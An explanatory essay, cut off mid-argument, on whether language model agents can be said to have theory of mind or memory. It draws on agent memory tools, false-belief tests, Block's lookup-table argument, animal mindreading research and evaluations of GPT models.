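# When to credit language model agents with theory of mind or persistent memory

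## The two questions and the systems they are asked about

A language model agent consists of a language model, which is a program that continues text, and the software that gives it inputs, runs the actions specified in its output and stores that output. These agents now do things that would count as understanding other people and remembering the past if a person did them. People disagree about whether these things should count as the same in an agent, partly because they use the word "agent" differently.

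One small case raises both questions. Marta works with an agent that can read and move files on her team's shared drive. On Friday her colleague Deniz saves the budget in a folder called Drafts and goes home. Marta then has the agent move the budget to a folder called Final, and asks where Deniz will look for it on Monday. The agent answers Drafts and adds a short note she can send to warn him. The note uses plain sentences, without bullet points. Five weeks earlier, in another conversation, Marta had mentioned that she can't stand bullet points.

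The prediction about Deniz looks like theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states and use them to predict and explain behaviour. The missing bullet points look like memory. Each also has a simpler explanation. The prediction may come from a close match to one of the many stories in the model's training text about people who search in the wrong place. The software may simply have pasted a line about bullet points into the model's input. Knowing how such an agent works helps to tell these explanations apart.

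### The parts of an agent

The university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", also called a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary computer code that builds the model's input, processes its answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task, in a loop that can run without a person steering each step. The model only takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When Marta's agent moves a file, the model produces text in an agreed format that names the operation and the file. The scaffold then performs the operation and puts the result back into the model's input.

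Information can sit in three places in such a system.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and with them its general knowledge and skills | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Training |
| Context window | The text the model can process at one time: instructions, the conversation so far, results from tools | At most as long as the conversation, and often less, because the scaffold may clear or summarise older parts | Each new message or tool result, and the scaffold's trimming |
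| External store | Files or a database outside the model | Until someone deletes it | Write and delete operations by the scaffold, the user or the developer |

In ordinary use the model is frozen, meaning that conversations do not change its weights. The same weights serve everyone who uses the model, so anything specific to Marta has to be in the context window or the store.

The context window involves a little more than text. As the model processes each token, it computes numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens, and the computer keeps these in a cache. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call the resulting links between earlier and later tokens "attention streams". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, classify such caches and the weights as internal memory, and text records and databases as external. The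 cache hardly needs its own row in the table, though, because if it is lost, the same weights can ordinarily recompute it from the same text, which takes time but loses no information.

### Writing to a store and reading from it

The company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes instructions for developers who want to add a store to an agent. Anthropic's *Memory tool* works through the case of a customer service ticket. Marta's preference would take the same route:

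1. The application (here, the scaffold) sends her message to the model, along with an entry that makes the memory tool available. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to check the memory directory before anything else, and to assume that the context window might vanish at any moment.
2. Marta writes that she doesn't want bullet points. The model outputs a request to create a file, say preferences.txt, containing the line "Marta prefers plain sentences, no bullet points".
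3. The application carries out the request on storage that it controls, such as a disk or a database, and returns a short confirmation as text.
4. The conversation ends. Its context window is gone, the weights are as they were, and the file remains.
5. Five weeks later a new conversation opens with none of the old text in it. The model outputs a request to view the directory. The application returns a list of file names and sizes.
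6. The model outputs a request for preferences.txt, and the application copies the contents into the context window.
7. The model produces the note for Deniz from a context that now includes the line about bullet points.

The model only requests storage operations, and the application controls whether and how they run. Anthropic advises developers to strip out sensitive data before it is written to a file, limit how large a file can grow, and delete files that nobody has opened for a long time. Developers may also choose what text to send back, and the model will process whatever it receives. If Marta or a prankster had typed the line into the file instead, steps 5 to 7 would run the same way.

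The file holds one sentence that the model distilled from the earlier conversation, not the conversation itself. The trip-planning example in Huang and colleagues' survey is similar. A user talks through a visit to Tokyo, and the store receives only a preference for trains with few transfers and a record that the user accepted the itinerary. Whatever the model leaves out at step 2 is unavailable at step 6, unless the scaffold has also kept the transcript.

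Consumer assistants call all of this "memory". In OpenAI's ChatGPT, the feature began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. The system wrote them only during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as an explicit request to remember something. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes the replacement, a background process that goes through many past chats and keeps a picture of the user up to date. For example, after the trip it replaces a note that the user is going to Singapore in July with a note that the user went. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%.

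According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so a memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. For personal accounts, a separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models. A chat can therefore shape a user's later conversations without ever affecting the model's weights.

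Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two memory mechanisms. Claude saves short topics during a chat, and it can also search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant passages and copies them into the context window. An older version, which Anthropic is phasing out, summarized the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic has therefore moved from synthesizing chats afterwards to saving notes during them, while OpenAI has moved the other way. Users can pause Claude's memory, which keeps the entries but stops their use, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. An experimental feature also lets users export their memories to another company's assistant, where a different model will read them.

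### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The other capacity got its name from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", by which they meant that an individual imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict what others will do. They deliberately did not require the chimpanzee's theory to be complete, or even good. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes a later, slightly fuller version of Premack's question, in which the ape has to attribute states of mind to another and use them both to predict and to explain what the other does.

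Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. They were out of reach in one of four ways, such as hanging from the ceiling or lying outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave her two photographs, one showing a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the man had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before he could move it.

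Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah saw the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them. They also considered three other explanations. She might have matched objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, but they could rule this out because every object appeared in every scene. She might have completed a sequence familiar from her own life. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do there, in which case she would be crediting him with a purpose but not with knowledge of his own. They conceded that they could not decide between the remaining explanations from this first experiment.

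Sarah and the man did not disagree about the facts, so she would choose the same photograph whether she relied on her own knowledge of how to reach a banana or worked out what he knew. A better test needs a case in which someone holds a false belief.

The false-belief task is one test of theory of mind. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where she will look for her marble. A child who considers only where the marble is now answers "in the box". The right answer is the basket, and to work it out the child has to keep Sally's belief apart from the marble's actual position. Van Duijn and colleagues use an equivalent story about a boy called Maxi, whose chocolate is moved from a blue cupboard to a green one in his absence. The example in which a budget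 moves from the Drafts folder to the Final folder while Deniz is at home has the same structure.

Sally's test is a large step beyond Sarah's. Thirty years after the original paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the experiments on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none, at that time, that they understand false beliefs. An animal could apparently have much of what Premack and Woodruff were looking for and still lack the ability that the Sally story tests. The same may be true of machines, so a yes or no answer to "does it have a theory of mind?" can obscure which of these abilities a system has.

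### The model, the conversation or the whole system

A yes or no answer also has to specify which entity it is about. "The agent" that predicted Deniz's mistake might be the weights, the conversation that produced the prediction, or the whole system of model, scaffold and store. Philosophers have recently debated a related question: if there are minds or mind-like states in language models, which entity do they belong to?

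Beckmann and Butlin review the main candidates. It is hard to assign one set of beliefs to the model, meaning an architecture with its weights, because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently across conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive turns of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many users at once. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, therefore settles on a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a slightly narrower one, the model as it runs in a single conversation. If a service switches models halfway through a chat, Chalmers counts one individual and Beckmann and Butlin count two.

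Others doubt that anything lasts even that long. Beckmann and Butlin report Jonathan Birch's argument that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of the computation with the next, and that these connections are too weak to make a persisting individual. They reply that attention streams also connect the steps. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these streams. This reply may not settle much, because the streams can be recomputed from the transcript and the weights, which Birch already took into account. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead makes a case for minds that belong to the character in the conversation, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) allows the word "I" to shift legitimately from one referent to another.

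None of the candidates so far includes a store that outlasts the conversation, which is a serious omission when the question is about memory. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to frame an AI self, including the weights, the single instance and a "scaffolded" system. Marta's case shows why the scaffolded system belongs on that list.

Whether the agent remembers that Marta dislikes bullet points depends on which system "the agent" refers to. The weights do not remember it. They were the same before and after she mentioned it, and if the application connects them to an empty store, the bullet points may well come back. It is doubtful that the present conversation remembers it. The conversation contains the information and the model uses it, but the conversation began five weeks after Marta stated her preference, so it could not have learned the preference then. Only the whole system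 received what she said, kept a record of it and used it later. Whether keeping a record amounts to remembering is a further question, which arises only for the whole system.

Changing the store can affect the memory, but even emptying it would not change the model's prediction about Deniz, because everything the model needed was in the current conversation. The general skill of making such predictions depends on the weights, which contain nothing about Deniz or his budget and would presumably work as well for Sally's marble. If the developer kept the store but replaced the model with a much weaker one, the line about bullet points would still be there to read, but the prediction might well be wrong.

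The scaffold can also matter for theory of mind. Van Duijn and colleagues mention agents that failed to coordinate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, but played reasonably well once the scaffold added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. A tester who examined only the model would have reported a failure and missed the system's modest success. The same textbook rates behavioural evidence on theory of mind as extensive for bare models but sparse for agents in interaction, and lists no studies of what happens inside the model during such interactions. By contrast, the products that people credit with memory are whole systems.

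## The difference between retrieving an answer and working it out

Marta's agent predicted that Deniz would look in Drafts. It may have worked this out from what Deniz had seen, or the model may have matched Marta's question to a similar story in its training text. A stored answer would give Marta little reason to trust the next prediction, when the details will be different. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to judge a mind by its behaviour. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends such judgements but treats the possibility that a machine has memorised its behaviour as the best argument against them.

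### Block's machine

That argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first improved the idea. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so he dropped the judge. On the improved version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks whatever. (By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.) He then argued as follows:

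1. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A large enough team could in principle write down every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. Block suggests that they reply as his Aunt Bertha might.
3. A very simple machine could converse from this list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
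4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, which was supposed to be all there is to intelligence.
5. But the machine has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.
6. So the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces them.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Block supports it with a story about a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block thinks the real fault is that looking things up in a list is too simple a process, not that the answers are copied. The machine would be no more intelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He admits that he can't say much about what a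 richer process would be, but he says it need not resemble the human one. He would count Martians with quite different mental machinery as intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows this. To defend this view, one has to find something missing from the machine's behaviour even though all its replies are sensible.

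A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

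This seems right about definitions. But people who test language models mostly want evidence, and an impossible machine is a poor reason to distrust evidence. Block accepts that we normally find out whether a system is intelligent by looking at what it can do, adding only that this can mislead us.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine. He also thought that a smaller version of his machine might postpone the explosion long enough to get through a normal conversation. It could use a limited vocabulary, store openings shared by several conversations only once, and fall back on a set of tricks when the list ran out. This smaller machine is a much more realistic worry for language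 models than the complete list.

A complete list of replies would still give the right answer if a tester changed the question, because it would contain a reply to the changed question too. A machine of realistic size could not store such a list, so its behaviour under changed conditions is still evidence of whether it works answers out. If a tester keeps altering the story and the answers stay right, at some point storage can no longer explain them.

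### How many stories a list can hold

Suppose a story consists of ten events, each drawn from 100 possibilities, such as "Deniz goes home" or "Marta moves the budget to Final". There are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ such stories. Many would make no sense, but even if only one in a million made sense, 10¹⁴ would remain, or 100 for every weight in a model with a trillion weights.

No stored list covers all 10²⁰ stories. If a model had memorised a trillion of them with their answers, a randomly chosen story would have a one in a hundred million chance of being among them. But testers rarely choose at random. They tend to write stories that resemble the one about Sally and her marble, which are the stories most likely to have been in the model's training data.

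A template with blanks takes far less space to store than a list of the stories it covers. With 100 names, 100 objects and 100 places to choose from, the template "A puts X in P and leaves; B moves X to Q; A will look in P" covers 100 × 99 × 100 × 100 × 99 stories, or about 9.8 billion. Changing Sally to Deniz and the marble to a budget therefore doesn't rule out that a model is using the template.

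Programs that reply from templates can be convincing. Block describes ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also stored sentences containing "my" and brought them up later, when it had no better reply. The secretary of ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

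To tell whether a system is filling in a template, a tester has to change the order of events and not just the words. Suppose Deniz saves the budget in Drafts and goes home, and Marta moves it to Final. That evening Deniz logs in and opens it there. Marta then moves it to Archive, and the tester asks where Deniz will look for it next. A system that fills in the template will answer Drafts, and one that reports where the file is now will answer Archive. The right answer is Final, and a system can reach it by keeping a record of where each person last saw the file. This short procedure would handle every one of the 10²⁰ stories in which people learn things only by seeing them.

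### Four things called retrieval

When people say that a language model "just retrieves" its answers, they may have any of the following in mind.

| What the system retrieves | In the case of Deniz | What a tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised answer | The training text contained this story, or nearly this story, with its answer | New names and objects lead to errors |
| A memorised template | The model fills the blanks in "people look where they left things" | A new order of events leads to errors |
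| A fact from earlier in the context | The model uses "Deniz went home before the move" to work out what he believes | If the fact changes, the answer changes as it should |
| A line in an external store | The scaffold copies in a note made on Friday | If someone edits the note, the answer follows the edited note |

A model may give a correct answer from memory rather than understanding. If it had memorised "Drafts" as the answer to this exact question, Deniz's beliefs played no part in its response. This is a problem for testers because published tests end up in training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that critics discounted GPT-4's human-level scores on false-belief tasks for this reason, and that other researchers then wrote new tasks from scratch.

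Filling in a template is also a rival explanation for a correct answer, but it is less sharply distinct from working the answer out. In one altered task that Keller and Eisenmann describe, someone finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." The older model GPT-3.5 passed the original task but failed altered ones of this kind, as a system would if it were filling in the standard story. Yet many such errors disappeared when researchers spelled out that a person can see into a transparent bag, so the model may have lacked a fact about bags rather than a grasp of beliefs. Templates also vary in how crude they are. "People look where they left things" is crude, but "people look where they last saw things, or where someone they trust last told them the things were" is close to what most of us would say if asked how beliefs work.

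Fetching a fact from the context is different from retrieving an answer, because nobody could work out what Deniz believes without using facts about what he saw. The model fetches these facts through attention, the mechanism by which the processing of one token draws on earlier ones. This is retrieval, but the model can still have worked out the answer. Keller and Eisenmann give an example in which the facts come from the weights instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and researchers who traced the computation found that it went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model may have memorised each link, but it combined them to reach an answer.

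An external store can hold either sort of thing. If Friday's note reads "Deniz will look in Drafts", then whatever did the working out did it on Friday, and Monday's answer is only a copy. If the note reads "Deniz left at five", the model still has to do the work. So it helps to ask whether the system retrieved the answer or a premise from which it then worked out the answer. (Whether reading a note could also count as remembering is a different question.)

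The training objective alone can't settle whether a language model retrieved an answer or worked it out. Some critics think it can, because they believe a system trained to predict the next token could only ever stitch familiar strings together. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple goal can produce complicated means. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. This comparison doesn't show that any particular answer came from reasoning.

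### The same dispute about chimpanzees

The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer about Deniz in every version of his story so far. A system that uses this rule might understand that Deniz has a belief, or it might only know how people behave. Researchers who study apes have argued about this distinction for more than twenty years.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that the usual experiments can't show that chimpanzees think about what others see, want or know. They do accept that chimpanzees form general concepts of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what comes next.

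One of these experiments pits a low-ranking chimpanzee against a dominant one. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups between them and gives the low-ranking chimpanzee a head start. The low-ranking chimpanzee goes for the food more often if the dominant one did not watch it being hidden. It may understand that seeing leads to knowing, but it could do just as well by following the rule "don't go after food if the dominant was facing it when it was hidden".

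The experimenters added a control in which one dominant animal (Joe) watches the food being hidden and then another (Mary) competes for it. The low-ranking animal should be bolder with Mary if it understands that she doesn't know where the food is. According to Povinelli and Vonk, it could also be bolder because Joe, unlike Mary, was there and facing the food when it was hidden. They expected that "control will chase control with no end in sight".

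The lecture *Nonhuman Mindreading* quotes the philosopher Robert Lurz's general statement of the difficulty, which became known as the logical problem. An animal can't observe another animal's mental state directly, so it has to attribute the state on the basis of something observable, such as the direction of the other animal's gaze. Anything explained by mind-reading can therefore also be explained by saying that the animal predicts behaviour from the observable cue without attributing a mental state. Lurz examined the existing experiments in a book and, according to a review in American Scientist, found that none of them solved the problem.

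Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, argues that the sceptics' objection proves too much, because no single experiment could rule out the shortcut they propose, even with an adult human as the subject. A mind-reader has to know that a certain situation leads someone to see the food, and that seeing the food leads them to go and get it. Anyone who knows both also knows that the situation leads to getting the food, and can predict the behaviour from that link alone. Halina compares this with a puzzle about scientific theories that the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory uses unobservable things to link one observation to another, one could drop the unobservable things and keep the link. Physicists could drop electrons, for example, and keep a very long list of instrument readings. Hempel replied that this possibility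 is not a reason to drop unobservable things from a theory.

Halina proposes looking at many experiments together. Chimpanzees treat someone as not seeing an object when that person faces away, has closed eyes, or stands behind an opaque barrier. If these situations share no observable feature, not seeing is the best candidate for what unites them. Lurz had suggested that "direct line of gaze" might unite them instead. Halina replies that some experiments removed looking from the scene. In one, the chimpanzees had to consider whether a competitor could see through a tunnel, not whether it was looking.

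Simple arithmetic shows why a collection of experiments could matter. Suppose there are six ways to miss an event and five consequences of missing it, such as searching in the wrong place or being surprised later. An animal that links every situation directly to every consequence needs 6 × 5 = 30 rules. An animal that groups the six situations under one inner state, and links that state to the five consequences, needs 6 + 5 = 11. If the second animal meets a seventh way of missing an event, it can make all five predictions after one lesson, while the first needs five lessons. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed a shared inner state of this kind, an "intervening variable", as the mark of mind-reading.

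Povinelli and Vonk could reply that the inner state might still stand for some abstract pattern of behaviour. Halina thinks this reply is too easy if sceptics choose the pattern only after seeing the results. She cites Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, who complained that the behaviour-rule account "predicts" new findings only once someone has discovered them. Their complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who explains a language model's every success by an unspecified template in its training data.

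### Experiments that might separate the two

Povinelli and Vonk proposed an experiment to get around this problem, adapted from an idea of the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee plays with two buckets, a red one that leaves her in darkness when she puts it over her head and a blue one that she can see through. She then has the chance to beg for food from two people who are wearing the buckets. The colours have to be arbitrary, and she must never have seen anyone else use the buckets. If she begs from the person in the blue one, she can't be relying on a rule about how people in buckets behave. She would have to extend her own experience of seeing to someone else.

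Researchers have since run several tests of this kind, often called goggles tests. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed 47 apes a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, about half of the apes found that it was opaque, and the others found that they could see through it. All then watched the same film, in which a man sees someone hide an object in one of two boxes and goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the object moves to the other box and then disappears from the scene. When the man came back and reached out between the boxes, the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where he had last seen the object. The other apes showed no preference. The result is suggestive but not very strong, because the difference in looking time had a p-value of 0.033 among the 30 apes in that comparison,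 and the apes' first looks did not differ between the groups.

Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, removed the other animal. Ravens learned to look through a peephole to find out where a person was hiding food in the next room. Later they hid their own food while a loudspeaker in the next room, now empty, played raven calls. When the peephole was open, the nine birds finished hiding their food sooner and returned to it less often than when the windows and peepholes were closed. They behaved much the same way when other ravens could watch them through the windows. But as a group, the nine birds did not reliably choose spots out of view of the peephole. Dogs did worse, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others’ visual access*.

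*Nonhuman Mindreading* suggests that these tests may not solve the problem. The raven might carry over only what it has learned about peepholes, and the ape what it has learned about the barrier. An animal could use these facts about objects without any idea of what another animal sees. The lecture raises a similar doubt about an experiment that Lurz designed with Carla Krachun, in which a chimpanzee has to predict that a competitor will take whichever grape looks larger through distorting glass. Looking large through this glass may simply be a property of the grape in its container. Halina expected as much. She lists Kristin Andrews and Lurz himself among those who found that none of the proposed experiments gives a compelling solution. Looking back on a book about chimpanzees he had published twenty years earlier, Povinelli wrote that his optimism about detecting higher-order thinking by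 experiment needed "considerable dampening".

A bucket test for Marta's agent could use two invented settings on the shared drive, "amber" and "teal". The agent would work under both and find out for itself that under amber it can't see the changes other people make. The tester would then tell it that Deniz was working under amber when Marta moved the budget, and ask where he will look for it. No story in the training text could supply the answer, since nobody has written about these settings. A sceptic could still object that the agent has learned only that file listings under amber are out of date, which is a fact about the software and not about Deniz.

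Halina's approach is easier to apply to language models. A tester could vary why Deniz misses the move (he is asleep, his connection fails, the notification goes to his spam folder) and what the model is asked, such as where he will look or whether Marta ought to warn him. Researchers can also look for the shared inner state directly in a language model, which is much harder in a chimpanzee. They would still need to agree on what the state has to do before it counts as representing a belief. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, thought that the animal research had run into trouble here because it was no longer clear what researchers were trying to find.

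## What a system needs in order to have a theory of mind

Some researchers report that language models have a theory of mind and others report that they don't. Both groups may be right, because they mean different things by it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish three claims that people make in the same words:

1. The model gives the answers people give about mental states.
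2. It also arrives at those answers by the same computation as people.
3. That computation is a theory, meaning a model of how mental states produce behaviour, which one inverts to infer mental states from behaviour.

Each claim includes the one before it. A theory of this sort predicts that if Deniz wants the budget and thinks it is in Drafts, he will open Drafts. Inverting the theory means working back from the fact that he opened Drafts to what he probably wanted and thought.

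### Matching people's answers and matching their computation

A system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to detect. Hu and colleagues use the example of the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal in front of a mirror. A subject that reaches for its own forehead presumably recognises itself. But an engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. The test can still be useful for children, because there is no reason to think they follow the robot's rule.

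*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti that would exclude the robot's kind of success. A valid task must require the subject to tell another's mental state apart from its own knowledge, and the tester must rule out simpler processes such as keyword matching. Which processes the tester must rule out depends on the subject, because a machine may have learned a rule that no child would have learned.

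People's answers are also an imperfect standard, because people make mistakes. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that someone with a false belief will look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias in an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It put the chance that the person would look where they believed the object to be at about 100%, and the chance that they would look in its true location at 0%. GPT-5 therefore matched people's answers less closely than a model with the human bias would have, but that is not a reason to think it understands beliefs less well.

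Hu and colleagues would rather test the computation. They worry that companies update their models on the test questions the models got wrong. That can raise scores without changing the computation, much as a longer list would improve a small version of Block's machine without making it more intelligent.

Psychologists disagree about which computation people use. People may have a theory, or they may simulate the other person by imagining themselves in that person's place and seeing what they would decide. They may also judge the other person's state of mind directly from visible features, such as the direction of a gaze. If people mostly simulate, the third claim is false even of people.

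Researchers can study a computation from outside by writing down several candidate formulas and seeing which best fits someone's choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, using a game in which an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. One formula only learns which choices were rewarded. Another tracks what the opponent tends to do, and a third also predicts how the opponent will react to the player's own choices. The third fitted the human players best. GPT-5's earnings in this game did not differ significantly from theirs, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human players. A good fit is still indirect evidence, since a formula can describe a player's choices without being what the player computes.

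It is also unclear how specialised the computation has to be. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced language models' correct false-belief answers largely to machinery that detects any mismatch between a representation and the facts.

### A causal model that need not be human

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) still requires a system to have a theory, but the theory need not resemble the human one. On this account, a system has a theory of mind if it has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, and that model is coherent, abstract and consistent. The model is coherent if it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It is abstract if it works the same way in situations that differ only on the surface. It is consistent if the system uses the same model to predict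 actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions.

To test this, the researchers invented two small worlds. In ContainerWorld, a character called Jason stands in the corner of a room, next to a closed box. A covered basket stands in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. There are 9 combinations of contents, 9 of beliefs and 3 of desires, so they could test it on all 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 cases.

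Suppose Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges. He thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples, but the reverse is true. We should expect him to cross the room to the basket, even though the box is closer. A system would answer "box" if it went by the actual contents instead of his beliefs, or if it considered only the walking distance.

MovieWorld has the same structure as the case of the apples and oranges, but with waiting in place of walking. Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or both. If he likes action films, dislikes romances, and thinks the first film is a romance and the second an action film, he should wait for the second.

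To test coherence, the researchers compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of several small rule-based programs. One program combined beliefs, desires and costs, and the others left out at least one of these. GPT-4o agreed best with the full program in both worlds. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the right answer in ContainerWorld is usually "box". Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o still agreed better with the full program than with one that always answered "box".

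The test for abstractness was whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers to the matching cases in the other. With a fully abstract model, the correlations would be close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's action, given his beliefs and desires | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| His beliefs, given his action and desires | .78 | .68 to .85 |
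| His desires, given his action and beliefs | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| His beliefs and desires together, given his action | .39 | .20 to .57 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that the other set accounts for. That share is about 61% for beliefs, 23% for actions and only 3% for desires.

The consistency study compared GPT-4o with itself, within one world at a time. Suppose a system is told that Jason likes only apples and is sure that the basket holds some. It predicts that he will cross the room with probability 0.9 if he thinks the box holds only oranges, and with probability 0.1 if he thinks it holds apples or both fruits. Jason then crosses the room. If the three beliefs were equally likely beforehand, the system should conclude that he thinks the box holds only oranges with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. Muchovej and colleagues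 computed such figures from GPT-4o's own predictions and compared them with its direct answers. In a more lenient check, they fed the inferred belief or desire back in and tested whether GPT-4o would then predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both worlds.

The low correlations between the worlds may reflect a real difference between the choices. Fifty steps take less than a minute, while the later film means waiting another 85 minutes. A sensible person might expect Jason to cross a room for an apple but to sit through a romance rather than wait for the later film, so that person's answers would also differ between the worlds. The researchers suspect that the change from effort to time weakened GPT-4o's agreement with the full program. They deliberately avoided using human answers as the benchmark, so their results don't show how well people would do.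 None of this explains the inconsistency within a single world, which seems to me the more serious finding.

The study also tested an old model. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the tests took place that November. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to do no better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun on a newer one. On the curse-of-knowledge task, where GPT-5 was nearly perfect, GPT-4o was erratic. It gave the location that fitted the person's belief only 43% of the time when it hadn't been told where the object had gone, and about 77% of the time when it had. Although that is a different test, the gap between the two models is a reason not to assume that GPT-4o's failures carry over to newer ones.

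### Tiehen's causal argument

In 2026 the philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argued that no standard language model could have such a causal model, however well it did on tests. His argument runs as follows:

1. No system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models learn only statistical associations, and they start with no causal assumptions.
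3. So they don't understand causation.
4. A theory of mind is a causal theory, made up of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
5. A system that lacks this theory has no concept of belief or desire.
6. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief or desire.

He also concludes that a language model could produce the sentence "It is raining" but could not assert it. On the analysis he favours, a speaker who asserts that it is raining must intend the listener to believe it because the listener recognises that intention.

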